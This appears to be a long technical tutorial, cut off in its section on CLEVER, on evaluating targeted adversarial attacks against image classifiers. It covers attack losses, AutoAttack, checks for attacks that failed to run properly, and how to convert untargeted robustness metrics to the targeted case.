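The score reveals poor implementations of an attack. APGD is a form of projected gradient descent that adjusts its own step size. On CIFAR-10 under L1, the original version of APGD scored 90.9%, while the version in the ART library scored 26%. ART restarts the attack five times by default, so it used up the allowed passes before it could try smaller budgets.

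However, the score is relative to the attacks in the pool. If they all share a weakness, the best one still scores close to 1. The score also rates attacks, so a high score does not indicate how robust a model is.

The published rankings don't show which attack is best at reaching a target, because Cinà and colleagues ran the attacks only in their untargeted form. One version of APGD aims at several classes in turn, but it counts the best result as an untargeted success. Rankings can differ between the two goals. On the logit pairing model, Brendel and colleagues found that Carlini and Wagner's attack did better than DDN when untargeted, with a median distance of 0.10 versus 0.15, but worse when targeted, with 0.70 versus 0.58.

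### A targeted version of the score

The formula carries over with image-target pairs in place of images, and the share of pairs whose target the attack hasn't reached in place of robust accuracy. For the 15 pairs in the example, that share starts at 100%, the best attack's area is 8.47, and ε₀ is 14, the distance from image 5 to dog. Suppose a weaker attack always needs two more steps than necessary. Its area, with distances capped at 14, is 10.27, and its optimality is (14 − 10.27) / (14 − 8.47), or 67%.

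But a single hard pair sets ε₀. If the distance from image 5 to dog were 40 instead of 14, the same attack would score 94%, although its error on the other 14 pairs hasn't changed. The longer range adds a large area that both attacks share, so the difference between them looks small. If no attack reaches one of the targets, ε₀ has no finite value and the score is undefined.

Both problems are more likely in a targeted evaluation because some targets are very hard to reach. Fixing the upper limit in advance and using it for every attack solves both. With a limit of 14, the score stays at 67% even when the hardest pair is 40 steps away.

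### Fixed budgets and areas under curves

Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, criticise two common alternatives to the optimality score. They object to success rates at a fixed budget because an attack may do well at one budget and badly at another, and to areas under robust accuracy curves because the area depends on the model's clean accuracy. Several of them also developed *AttackBench*, so they have an interest in the comparison, but anyone can check both objections with arithmetic.

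The objection to fixed budgets also applies to targeted runs. Suppose a second classifier has every target 8 steps away. At a budget of 7 steps, the targeted success rate is 40% on the example's classifier and 0% on the second, but at a budget of 8 it is 40% and 100%. One extra step reverses which classifier looks more robust, even though their median distances, 9 and 8, are close.

A badly chosen budget can also hide differences between attacks. For their L∞ tests, Brendel and colleagues tried to choose budgets at which the best attack would succeed about half the time. In the targeted test on the logit pairing model, their budget of 0.04 was so large that each of the three attacks failed on only 0.6% to 1.5% of images, and the test barely distinguished them.

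A fixed budget is still reasonable when the threat model specifies it. If the attacker can't change a pixel by more than 8 steps, the success rate at 8 measures what the evaluator wants to know, and the curve shows how much that rate depends on the exact limit.

The objection to areas mostly doesn't apply to targeted runs. In the untargeted case, image 6 has a distance of 0 because the model already gets it wrong, which lowers the mean distance to the nearest wrong class from 4.8 for five images to 4.0 for six. In a targeted run on correctly classified images, no target is reached before the attack, so every model's curve starts from the same point. Even if the evaluator keeps the misclassified images, the only image-target pairs with a distance of 0 are those where the model already outputs the target. With random targets on ImageNet, a model that misclassifies 20% of images would start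 with about 0.02% of its targets already reached.

Areas have a different weakness in targeted runs because the hardest pairs dominate them. If the distance from image 5 to dog rises from 14 to 40 steps, the mean over all pairs rises from 8.5 to 10.2 and the median stays at 9. The model looks more robust on average, but the attacker can still get image 1 classified as a dog with a change of 2 steps.

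The same weakness would affect a targeted version of the score that Scionis and colleagues use to rank models. They divide the area under a model's robust accuracy curve by the area for a hypothetical best model, whose distance on each image is the largest that any model achieved. If the score were computed over image-target pairs, a model could improve it by making a few remote targets even more remote. Publishing the median and the whole success-budget curve is a safer way to compare models in a targeted evaluation, with separate curves for the easiest and hardest targets if the evaluator has attacked every class.

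## Checking that the attack was strong enough

A low targeted success rate can mean that the model is robust or that the attack is weak, since a miss shows only that one search didn't reach the target class. Carlini and colleagues warn that attacks very often fail because of a correctable mistake in applying them.

Fixing the target makes the search harder. An untargeted attack succeeds by crossing any boundary. On image 1 of the six-image example, the boundary with dog is 2 steps away, while an attack aimed at truck has to cover 9 steps. The gradient at the original image describes the model's behaviour nearby, so it is a worse guide 9 steps away. A step that raises the truck logit may also raise the dog logit faster, which moves the image into dog instead of truck. Settings that are good enough for an untargeted attack, such as ten iterations, can be much too weak for a targeted one.

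### Four losses for a targeted attack

A gradient-based attack can't follow success itself, because success is a yes-or-no result with no slope. It follows a loss instead. Let z_i be the logit of class i, y the true class and t the target, and let z_(1), z_(2) and so on be the logits in descending order. These are four common losses, written so that a lower value is better for the attacker:

- cross-entropy to the target: −z_t + ln( sum of e^(z_j) over all classes j )
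- Carlini-Wagner margin: ( highest z_i with i ≠ t ) − z_t
- targeted difference-of-logits ratio (DLR): (z_y − z_t) / ( z_(1) − (z_(3) + z_(4))/2 )
- minimal-difference loss: sum of max(0, z_i + δ − z_t) over all classes i ≠ t, with δ = 10⁻¹⁵

Cross-entropy has a bad reputation as an attack loss because of its untargeted form. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) shows that when the model gives the true class a probability of almost 1, the gradient of the untargeted loss is almost 0 and may round to exactly 0. On one CIFAR-10 model with a clean accuracy of 81.30%, an attack using untargeted cross-entropy left 79.67% of images correctly classified, while an attack using the targeted DLR loss left 41.16%. Dividing the model's logits by a constant made the cross-entropy attack much stronger.

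The targeted form behaves differently. If p_i is the probability of class i, its gradient is:

(p_t − 1) × gradient of z_t + sum of p_i × gradient of z_i over all i ≠ t

At the start of a search, p_t is close to 0, so the target's logit has a weight close to −1 and the gradient doesn't vanish. It vanishes when p_t is close to 1, by which time the attack has succeeded. However, in 32-bit arithmetic, the target's probability rounds to 0 if its logit is more than about 104 below the largest logit. Software that computes the probability before taking its logarithm then returns an infinite loss. Computing the loss directly from the logits avoids this.

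The Carlini-Wagner margin is the targeted margin with its sign reversed. Its gradient involves only two logits, the target's and the highest among the other classes. If the target is truck and cat has the highest logit, the attack raises truck's logit and lowers cat's, ignoring dog's until it overtakes cat's. The attack then lowers dog's logit while cat's rises again, and the search can zigzag between the two. Croce and Hein add that extreme scaling of the logits could in principle hide this margin's gradient too.

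The DLR divides by a difference of logits to remove the scale. Its denominator averages the third- and fourth-largest logits because, with the third alone, the ratio would equal 1 and the gradient would be zero whenever the true class ranked first and the target third. The formula therefore needs at least four classes. Croce and Hein compared the untargeted versions of three losses on 43 models, using the same search method each time. The mean robust accuracy was 54.00% with cross-entropy, 49.46% with the margin and 48.53% with the DLR.

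For a targeted evaluation, however, the DLR has a serious defect, because its numerator compares the target only with the true class. The ratio turns negative as soon as truck (the target) scores higher than cat (the true class), even if dog scores higher than both. And while the target's score is far below the top score, the attack can improve the ratio by lowering the scores of the third- and fourth-ranked classes, which doesn't bring the target any closer to being the predicted class.

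Lin, Lucas and colleagues (2021) designed the minimal-difference loss specifically for targeted attacks in *Constrained Gradient Descent*. It sums the leads of all the classes ahead of the target, so the attack tries to reduce them all at once. The loss reaches zero only when the target ranks first. The gradient is then also zero, so the attack stops just past the boundary, and rounding the saved image may reverse the result. If the target starts behind hundreds of classes, the loss can also fall because the target has overtaken weak classes, even if it is no closer to the top class. Lin, Lucas and colleagues (2023) report in *Group-based Robustness* that the loss outperforms both the Carlini-Wagner margin and the DLR in targeted attacks. Because they designed the loss themselves, an evaluator should check this on the model being tested.

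The losses can rank the same candidates differently. Suppose an attack on image 1 has a budget of 9 steps, enough to reach truck, and the search passes through two candidates. One is the near miss from the section on margins, with logits of 2.0 for cat, 3.1 for dog, 0.5 for ship and 2.9 for truck. The other is a narrow hit, with logits of 2.5, 2.4, 2.3 and 2.6 in the same order.

| Loss (lower is better for the attacker) | Near miss | Narrow hit | Candidate with the lower loss |
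|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy to the target | 1.00 | 1.24 | the miss |
| Carlini-Wagner margin | 0.2 | −0.1 | the hit |
| Targeted DLR | −0.49 | −0.40 | the miss |
| Minimal-difference | 0.2 | 0 | the hit |

Under two of the four losses, an attack that keeps the candidate with the lowest loss would discard a successful image. To avoid this, the attack can check at every step whether the model outputs the target and keep any image that succeeds, whatever its loss.

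No loss is best on every model. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) found that the margin loss was the most reliable on average but sometimes did worse than cross-entropy. Switching between losses within one run worked better than using one throughout. Combining cross-entropy with the margin loss lowered robust accuracy by a further 1.05 percentage points on average, and combining cross-entropy with the DLR loss lowered it by a further 1.39. These results are for untargeted attacks, but trying at least two losses is sensible for targeted attacks too.

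### Why untargeted evaluations run targeted attacks

Strong untargeted evaluations target each wrong class in turn. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato et al., 2019) explains why, using a model with one input value and three classes. Moving the input to the right raises the score of one wrong class, but not enough to overtake the true class within the perturbation budget. Moving it to the left raises the score of the other wrong class until it does overtake the true class. An ordinary attack follows whichever wrong class scores higher at its starting point, so half of all random starts lead to the right and fail. With two random starts, this attack succeeds with probability 1 − 0.5², or 75%, while an attack that uses one start for each wrong class always succeeds.

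Their MultiTargeted attack does this for any number of classes. On each restart it picks the next wrong class t and maximises z_t − z_y. Gowal and colleagues prove that for a linear model, one restart per wrong class always finds the best attack if the set of permitted inputs is convex, as it is under an L∞ budget. They also tested the ordinary attack on a million random linear classifiers with three classes. With two restarts, it succeeded on 96.16% of the inputs that an attacker could get misclassified, and on 92.39% of those with only one reachable wrong class. Ordinary attacks therefore tend to miss more when few wrong classes are reachable, as is the case for a robust model.

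On real networks, the gains were small, and one result went the other way. These are the robust accuracies after attacks with the same number of gradient steps:

| Model | Budget (L∞) | Ordinary PGD | MultiTargeted | Best of all runs per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained, MNIST | 0.3 | 88.21% | 88.43% | 88.18% |
| Adversarially trained, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 44.51% | 44.05% | 44.03% |
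| TRADES, CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 53.70% | 53.07% | 53.05% |

TRADES is a variant of adversarial training. The last column also includes a third attack, which alternates between the margin and MultiTargeted losses. Gowal and colleagues think many random starts matter more than the choice of loss on MNIST because the model is far from linear around its test images.

Gowal and colleagues attacked two ImageNet networks from the same research group, one of which had extra layers for removing noise. The denoising network looked more robust under the ordinary untargeted attack, but the two were about equally robust under MultiTargeted. The denoising network had also done better in earlier tests with random targets. They suggest that attacks can reach fewer wrong classes on that network, which would make a random target harder to reach without making it any harder to cause some error.

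Croce and Hein built the same idea into AutoAttack. Its four parts are:

1. APGD on the untargeted cross-entropy;
2. APGD on the targeted DLR, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn;
3. FAB, which looks for the smallest successful change, also aimed at nine classes;
4. Square Attack, which uses random search and no gradients, with 5,000 queries.

The nine targets are the wrong classes with the highest logits on the original image. They include every wrong class on CIFAR-10, but only nine of 999 on ImageNet. An image counts as fooled if any part of the attack causes any misclassification, so the result is an untargeted score.

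Targeted APGD left a lower robust accuracy than the untargeted DLR version on 35 of 36 models for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The largest drop was from 48.41% to 35.93%. Targeted FAB did better than untargeted FAB on 29 of 32 models. The comparison wasn't quite even, since the untargeted attacks got five restarts and the targeted ones got nine targets. On MNIST, the targeted versions usually did worse. AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for 48 of 49 models without random components, and for 13 of them the drop was more than 10 percentage points.

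Later papers have mostly built on this design. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) chooses the component attacks automatically, repeatedly adding the one that brings the largest improvement per extra iteration. *Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack* (2022) uses "Targeted AutoAttack" for the version whose APGD-DLR and FAB components aim at target classes. "Targeted" here describes how the attack searches, so the resulting score is not a targeted success rate.

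In 2026, Melis and colleagues still used AutoAttack to test their networks, and Scionis and colleagues included targeted runs in their untargeted evaluation. In a 2025 untargeted comparison, Cinà and colleagues named σ-zero, DDN, PDPGD and APGD as the most consistent attacks. They advise auditing an attack's code before trusting it, because differences in restarts or loss can change the result greatly. For a targeted evaluation, a reasonable starting point is APGD with two losses and several restarts, plus one attack that doesn't use gradients, with the best result kept for each image-target pair.

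### Checks to run, in order

The easiest check is to confirm that a larger budget never lowers the success rate. Any image that reaches the target within a budget of 8 also counts for a budget of 12, so if the rate falls from 40% to 35% between those budgets, the search missed valid images. The evaluator should also compare individual image-target pairs, because the total can hold steady or rise even when some pairs that succeeded at the smaller budget fail at the larger one. Carlini and colleagues recommend a similar comparison between attacks, since an iterative attack that does worse than a single-step attack probably contains a mistake.

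Next, the evaluator removes the limit on the size of the change and checks that the attack reaches nearly every target. This takes a larger budget than an untargeted test. With pixel values between 0 and 1, an L∞ budget of 0.5 lets the attacker turn any image into the same plain grey, and Carlini and colleagues point out that no model can then do better than guessing. But the model assigns the grey image to only one class, so this argument shows only that one target is reachable. At a budget of 1, the attacker can turn any image into any other, so every class that the model outputs for at least one valid image is reachable. The attack can legitimately miss a target only if the model never outputs that class. The evaluator can rule this out by finding one real image that the model assigns to the target.

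The third check is to double the number of iterations. If success rises, say from 40% to 52%, the attack hadn't converged, and the evaluator should keep doubling until the rate levels off. Carlini and colleagues say that white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet under L∞ at 8/255 generally converge within 100 or 1,000 iterations, but they mention one case that needed a million. Easy targets converge first, so it is best to look at the hard ones separately.

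A level curve doesn't prove that the search was good, though. Croce and Hein found that with a fixed step size, the loss often stops improving after a few iterations, at a poor value. Doubling the iterations then changes nothing, and only a different step size helps. APGD starts with a step size of twice the perturbation budget. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the recent steps improved the loss, or if the best loss hasn't improved since the previous checkpoint and the step size wasn't halved there. After halving, it continues from the best image so far.

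The fourth check is the number of restarts. Carlini and colleagues cite evidence that at least ten random starting points are effective. If each start has a 5% chance of finding the target, ten starts find it 40% of the time and fifty find it 92% of the time. Gowal and colleagues suggest tuning the attack with one start and then spending the remaining compute on more starts. However, extra starts can't make up for a poor loss function. On Gowal and colleagues' CIFAR-10 models, ordinary PGD stopped improving as they added restarts, and a single MultiTargeted restart per class was more effective than hundreds of ordinary ones.

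The fifth check compares different attacks image by image. An attack with full access to the model should succeed wherever an attack with less access does. If a gradient-free attack or an image from a surrogate reaches a target that the gradient-based attack missed, the model may be hiding useful gradients. One CIFAR-10 defence in Croce and Hein's tests shows the pattern clearly:

| Attack | Robust accuracy |
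|---|---|
| None | 79.28% |
| FAB, targeted | 79.28% |
| APGD, cross-entropy | 39.99% |
| APGD, targeted DLR | 32.34% |
| Square Attack, no gradients | 20.44% |
| Best result for each image | 18.50% |

An evaluator who ran only FAB would have concluded that the defence was perfect. Square Attack fooled the most images, but the other attacks fooled a further 1.94% of the test set. In a targeted evaluation, the same comparison applies to each image-target pair.

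### Indicators of failed optimization

The checks so far look mainly at results. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, examine the search itself. They define six warning signs, each with a remedy, and they state the attack in its targeted form, so the signs carry over directly:

| Warning sign | How to detect it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | the gradient is zero or its computation fails | replace the faulty component's derivative with the identity |
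| Unstable predictions | the loss varies by at least 10% on average across 100 tiny random changes | average the loss over many random draws |
| Silent success | the search found a hit but returned a miss | return the best image from the whole search |
| Incomplete optimization | the best loss still fell by at least 1% of its total range in the last 10 iterations | adjust the step size or add iterations |
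| Transfer failure | the image fools the surrogate but not the real model | attack a closer copy of the full defence |
| Failure without a budget | the attack misses even with unlimited changes | change the loss |

Suppose the loss falls from 6.0 to 1.0 during a search, including a drop from 1.2 to 1.0 in the last ten iterations. Those iterations account for 0.2 of the total drop of 5.0, or 4%, so the search stopped too early.

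Transfer failure can occur even when the evaluator has full access to the model. If a defence compresses each image before classifying it, and the evaluator leaves out the compression because it has no useful gradient, the evaluator is optimising the attack on a surrogate.

Pintor and colleagues found silent success in the projected gradient descent code of four popular libraries: Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks. Each returned the last image of the search, even if an earlier one had succeeded. Evaluators should check whether their own version still does this. In a targeted evaluation, the test for an earlier success must be whether the model output the target, since a test for any misclassification would also accept other wrong classes.

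The instability measure may give false warnings on very easy targets when the loss is the Carlini-Wagner margin. It divides each change in the loss by the loss on the original image. That loss is close to zero when the target nearly ties with the true class, so a harmless variation looks large.

Pintor and colleagues recommend looking for the first two signs on a small random sample before running the full attack, because either one can make the run useless. After the run, the evaluator checks for silent success, incomplete optimization and transfer failure, and repeats the attack on the affected images. If none of these appears and the attack still fails, the evaluator finally runs it without a budget on a small sample. Even when no sign appears, a stronger attack may succeed.

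### The consistency test

An evaluator who has run both targeted and untargeted attacks can use the results of each to correct the other. If a targeted attack makes the model misclassify an image, the untargeted result must also count that image as misclassified, provided that the model, budget and validity rules are the same.

Suppose a model classifies 100 images correctly, and an untargeted attack fools it on 60 of them. Targeted runs then fool it on 57. Of these, 45 are classified as a run's chosen target, and the other 12 are misclassified only as classes other than the run's target. The untargeted attack had already succeeded on 48 of the 57 images but failed on the other 9. The evaluator must therefore correct the untargeted result from 60 to 69 of 100, which lowers robust accuracy from 40% to 31%.

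The totals alone wouldn't have revealed the problem, because 57 is less than 60. The evaluator has to compare lists of images and include targeted runs that missed their target but caused another error.

The overlap also gives a rough idea of how many images both attacks missed. The untargeted attack found 48 of the 57 images (84%) that the targeted runs got misclassified. If it found the same share of all the images that an attacker could get misclassified, there would be about 71 such images (60 / 0.84). The real number is probably higher, because both attacks tend to miss the same difficult images.

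Untargeted attacks can also correct targeted results. If an untargeted attack on a cat produces "truck", then truck is reachable, and the evaluator should record a hit for that pair even if the run aimed at truck failed. A targeted run can also supply a hit for a different target. In the earlier near miss on image 1, an attack aimed at truck with a budget of 8 produced "dog", so the image counts as a miss for truck and a hit for dog.

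## Converting untargeted robustness metrics to the targeted case

Most robustness metrics count any wrong output as a failure, and papers often treat this as the default. *SDM (2026)*, which presents a robustness evaluation tool, uses "adversarial example" to mean only the untargeted kind. An evaluator can adapt such a metric to targeted attacks by replacing "any wrong class" in its definition with "the target". This always produces a number, but it may not measure what readers familiar with the original metric expect.

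### Four tests for a converted metric

A converted metric keeps its meaning if it passes four tests:

- **Attack strength:** a stronger attack never makes the model look more robust. "Stronger" here means that the attack reaches every target the weaker one reaches, and at least one more.
- **Bounds:** attacks and certificates still bound the metric from the same sides as before.
- **Easiest target:** if the evaluator uses the easiest target for each image, the result equals the untargeted score.
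- **Class count:** a given value means the same for models with different numbers of classes.

A metric that fails one of these can still be useful, but the evaluator has to say what it no longer measures.

### Robust accuracy

In the six-image example, the random-target success rate at a budget of 8 steps is 40%. An evaluator could subtract this from 100% and report "60% targeted robustness". Readers used to robust accuracy would assume that 60% of the images are safe, although only one of the five correctly classified images withstands attacks toward every target.

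The subtraction is sound. A stronger attack can only lower the result, and an attack still gives an upper bound. With the easiest targets, the result is 20%, and multiplying it by the clean accuracy of 5/6 gives 17%, the robust accuracy over all six images. But calling an average over random targets "robustness" is misleading. Publishing the success rate and stating the rule for choosing targets is clearer.

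Some papers instead report accuracy under a targeted attack, meaning the share of images that the model still classifies correctly. This metric fails the attack-strength test because it depends on what the attack does when it misses the target. Suppose one attack on the 15 image-target pairs reaches 4 targets, causes other errors in 6 pairs and leaves 5 correct, for an accuracy of 33%. A stronger attack reaches all 6 reachable targets but returns the original image whenever it misses, so 9 pairs stay correct and the accuracy rises to 60%.

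Accuracy under a targeted attack also overstates how well a model resists errors in general. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization (2022)* gives these figures for one CIFAR-10 model under attacks of ten steps:

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Least likely target | 73.08% |
| Random target | 70.24% |
| Untargeted | 53.98% |

The model appears most robust against the least likely target because that target is the hardest to reach.

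Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, examined a defence whose inventors had tested it only against targeted attacks. The inventors had claimed 27.9% accuracy on ImageNet at a budget of 16/255. Engstrom and colleagues ran up to 1,000 steps of projected gradient descent, where the inventors' code used 20 by default, and got these results:

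- under the targeted attack, the model output the target for 98.6% of images and the true class for 0.6%, which leaves 0.8% for other wrong classes;
- under an untargeted attack, the accuracy was 0.1%.

The inventors replied that their figure came from other models, which they hadn't released. The conversion made little difference here because the model failed under both attacks. Most of the overestimate came from running too few steps.

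Another approach is to keep the untargeted metric and add a second one. *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification (2025)* uses a score that falls as a model's performance drops under attack, but treats it as incomplete for targeted attacks. The paper adds a score that falls as the model's internal representation of a sound approaches the one the attacker chose, then combines the two. The combined score may fail the attack-strength test, because an attack could get closer to its target while reducing performance less. Reporting the two scores separately avoids this.

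### From random-target success to untargeted success

Evaluators often have a random-target success rate and want to know how often an attacker could cause any error. Let R be the random-target success rate, U the untargeted success rate and K the number of classes. For each correctly classified image, let h be the number of wrong classes the attacker can reach within the budget.

A random target is one of K − 1 wrong classes, so it succeeds with probability h/(K − 1). The untargeted attack succeeds whenever h is at least 1. There are two cases:

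- if h = 0, both attacks fail;
- if h ≥ 1, the untargeted attack scores 1, and h/(K − 1) ≤ 1 ≤ h.

Averaging over the images gives R ≤ U ≤ (K − 1)R. Since a rate can't exceed 1, the full relation is:

R ≤ U ≤ min(1, (K − 1)R)

With two classes, R and U are equal. In the six-image example, K is 4 and R is 40%, so U must lie between 40% and 100%, and its actual value is 80%.

With many classes, the range is too wide to be useful. Suppose R is 0.5% on a model with 1,000 classes. Then (K − 1)R is 999 × 0.005, or about 5, so U could be anywhere from 0.5% to 100%. U is 0.5% if the attacker can move one image in 200 to every wrong class but can't change how the model classifies the others, and 100% if the attacker can move every image to about five wrong classes.

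We could conclude that U is below 10% on such a model only if R were below about 0.01%, or one hit in 10,000 pairs. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 images, each tested with one random target, with no hits.

*Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization (2019)* shows how much the relation varies between real ImageNet models. It tested three networks at a budget of 4/255, on the first 1,000 test images:

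| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under untargeted attack | Random-target success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 69.2% | 39.7% | 0.5% |
| Denoising layers | 69.7% | 38.9% | 0.4% |
| The paper's method | 72.7% | 47.0% | 0.4% |

The last two networks have the same random-target success rate, but their accuracies under untargeted attack differ by 8.1 percentage points. Under untargeted attack, the adversarially trained network misclassified about 43% of the images it had originally classified correctly, roughly 85 times the random-target rate. At 16/255, another adversarially trained network had a random-target rate of 40% and an untargeted rate of about 90%, a ratio of only about 2.3. No fixed factor therefore converts one rate into the other.

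Estimating U as 1 − (1 − R)^(K−1), which treats the targets as independent, is unreliable. For the adversarially trained network at 4/255, this gives 99%, compared with the measured 43%. The untargeted attack may have missed some images, but the gap is probably mainly because the reachable targets are concentrated in a few vulnerable images.

The inequality assumes ideal attacks that find every reachable target. With real attacks, the measured R is usually too low, so (K − 1)R may not be an upper limit on U. The measured U can also be too low. On CIFAR-10, *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* found that an ordinary untargeted attack left one network with 55.26% accuracy, while targeting every class in turn left it with 49.79%. The lower limit still holds with weak attacks because each targeted hit proves that an error is possible, so the true U is at least the measured R,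 apart from sampling error.

### Different numbers of classes

Random-target success fails the class-count test. Suppose the developer in the six-image example merges ship and truck into one class, "vehicle", and the model outputs "vehicle" whenever it would have output either. The network and the images are the same, but each image now has two wrong classes. The distance to "vehicle" is the smaller of the distances to ship and truck. At a budget of 8, the rates on images 1 to 5 change as follows:

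| Classes | Random-target success | Untargeted success |
|---|---|---|
| cat, dog, ship, truck | 6 of 15 (40%) | 4 of 5 (80%) |
| cat, dog, vehicle | 5 of 10 (50%) | 3 of 5 (60%) |

Merging the classes lowers the untargeted rate, because turning the ship into a truck is no longer an error, but it also removes several hard targets, which raises the random-target rate.

An evaluator might try to correct for this with a chance level. A model that guesses uniformly among K classes outputs a randomly chosen target with probability 1/K, which is 25% for four classes and 0.1% for 1,000. It misclassifies an input with probability (K − 1)/K, which is 75% for four classes and 99.9% for 1,000. The usual correction for chance would turn the 40% in the example into (0.40 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25), or 20%.

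This correction doesn't suit an evaluation that starts from correctly classified images. Without an attack, the model outputs the target for none of them, so the natural starting point is zero, but a model that resisted every attack would get a corrected score of −33%. Uniform guessing is a useful reference only when the attack destroys nearly all the information in the image. Otherwise, the evaluator should use the random-noise baseline described earlier and compare models on the classes they share.

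### Distances

Distance converts better than success rate. For a correctly classified image x with true class y, let d_t(x) be the smallest change that makes the model output t. Then:

untargeted distance of x = minimum of d_t(x) over all classes t ≠ y

The untargeted distance is the smallest of the targeted distances, because the model must assign the closest misclassified input to one of the wrong classes. For image 1, the targeted distances are 2, 7 and 9 steps, so the untargeted distance is 2.

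The evaluator has to take the minimum distance across target classes for each image before averaging. In the six-image example, this gives distances of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10, with a mean of 4.8. Averaging by target class first gives 9.3 for cat, 7.8 for dog, 9.0 for ship and 8.0 for truck. The smallest of these, 7.8, overstates the mean untargeted distance by more than half, because different images have different easiest targets.

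Upper and lower bounds on the targeted distances can both be converted into bounds on the untargeted distance. An attack gives an upper bound on each targeted distance, and the smallest of these is an upper bound on the untargeted distance. This bound is still valid if the evaluator tries only some of the targets, though it may be loose. A lower bound on the untargeted distance requires a lower bound for every wrong class, because an untested class could be closer than all the others.

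An evaluator can infer less about targeted distances from the untargeted distance than the other way around. The untargeted distance is a lower bound for every target class, but an upper bound only for the class that the attack produced. If the smallest adversarial change to an image has size 2 and produces the label "dog", the smallest change that produces "truck" could have size 3 or 300.

There is also no reliable conversion factor. Brendel and colleagues measured median distances that were 1.4 to 5.7 times as large for targeted attacks as for untargeted ones. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, reaching 90% success took 2.2 to 3.9 times as much mean squared error for an average target as for an untargeted attack, and 3.0 to 6.5 times as much for the hardest target. In L2 distance, these ratios are about 1.5 to 2.0 and 1.7 to 2.5.

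The same paper argues that the relative gap should shrink as images get larger. Let V be the smallest share of the space of possible inputs that the classifier assigns to any class. The paper proves that a guarantee of reaching a chosen class needs only a fixed extra L2 distance over the corresponding untargeted guarantee:

extra distance = √( ln(1/V) / π )

With 15 classes of equal size, this is about 0.93, regardless of image size. A given mean squared error corresponds to a larger L2 distance in a larger image, so the fixed extra distance is proportionally smaller. The proof assumes that no class is concentrated in a tiny part of the input space, but the paper's measurements show that real image classes are.

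The experiments only partly support the prediction. On photographs of vegetable seeds, the ratio of mean squared errors for an average target fell from 3.8 at 64×64 pixels to 2.3 at 400×400. On AI-generated images, which the model had to trace to one of ten generators, the ratio fell from 3.5 to 2.3 at 128×128 but was 3.9 at 400×400. The paper attributes such reversals to very small perturbations, which make the ratio sensitive to numerical error.

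### Margins

The untargeted margin is the highest wrong logit minus the true class's logit. Suppose an evaluator computes the targeted margin for each wrong class and takes the largest. The result always has the same sign as the untargeted margin, but its size can differ:

- **The true class still ranks first.** Every wrong class trails the true class, so each targeted margin is that class's logit minus the true class's logit. The largest of these is exactly the untargeted margin.
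- **A wrong class ranks first.** Its targeted margin is its lead over the second-ranked class. If the true class ranks second, this again equals the untargeted margin. If another wrong class ranks second, it is smaller, because that class is closer to the top than the true class is.

In the earlier near miss on image 1, the logits were 2.0 for cat, 3.1 for dog, 0.5 for ship and 2.9 for truck. The untargeted margin is 3.1 − 2.0 = 1.1. The largest targeted margin, for dog, is only 3.1 − 2.9 = 0.2. Both are positive, so the image counts as an error by either measure, but dog's logit is well above cat's and only slightly above truck's.

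The margin therefore passes the easiest-target test for whether the attack succeeded, but not for the margin's size. Using the target's logit minus the true class's logit would preserve the size too, because the largest such difference over wrong classes always equals the untargeted margin. For a single target, however, this difference can be positive even when a third class has the highest logit, so a near miss can look like a success.

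### Worst-case loss

The untargeted worst-case loss is the highest loss on the true class that any permitted change can produce. Its targeted counterpart is the lowest loss on the target:

minimum of −ln p_t(x') over all x' within ε of x

Here p_t(x') is the probability that the model gives to the target. A low targeted loss is now bad for the defender, so the bounds are reversed. An attack gives an upper bound on the lowest targeted loss, and a certificate gives a lower bound. The evaluator can report the negative of the targeted loss so that a higher value still means a less robust model.

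The easiest-target test fails because the untargeted loss uses the probability of the correct class and the targeted loss uses the probability of the target. Suppose the worst permitted change lowers the probability of the correct class, "cat", to 0.2. The untargeted loss is then 1.6, however the remaining 0.8 is split between "dog" and "truck". The loss on the easier target is 0.36 if "dog" gets 0.7 and "truck" gets 0.1, but 0.92 if each gets 0.4.

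A certified untargeted loss gives a lower bound on the targeted loss. If a proof shows that the probability of "cat" never falls below 0.2, no target class can have a probability above 0.8, so the targeted loss can't go below 0.22. A loss measured with an attack doesn't give this bound, because a stronger attack might lower the probability of "cat" further.

The loss that rules out a hit also depends on the number of classes, K. A target with a probability below 1/K can't be the model's output, so a loss above ln K rules out a hit. That limit is 1.39 for four classes and 6.91 for 1,000, so a targeted loss of 2 rules out a hit on a four-class model but not on a 1,000-class model.

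### CLEVER

CLEVER is a robustness score that estimates the size of the smallest successful perturbation without running an attack. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) defines it for both targeted and untargeted attacks, which makes it a useful case for the four tests.

The idea comes from *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (Hein and Andriushchenko, 2017), which proved lower bounds on the change needed to alter a classifier's decision on a particular input. If the predicted class leads the target by 3, and the lead can shrink by at most 2 for each unit of distance, the attacker has to move the input at least 1.5 units. This maximum rate of change is called the Lipschitz constant. For a large network, nobody can compute this constant exactly, so CLEVER estimates it from samples.

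For an image x with predicted class c and a target t, the targeted version works like this:

1. Compute the lead, which is the logit of c minus the logit of t.
2. Draw random points within a fixed radius of x, and compute the gradient of the lead at each point.
3. Measure the size of each gradient. For L2 distances this is its L2 norm, and for L∞ distances its L1 norm.
4. Divide the points into batches and keep the largest gradient size from each batch.
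5. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to these maxima. This is a distribution with a finite upper end, and CLEVER takes that end as its estimate of the Lipschitz constant.
6. Divide the lead at x by the estimate. If the result is larger than the sampling radius, report the radius instead.

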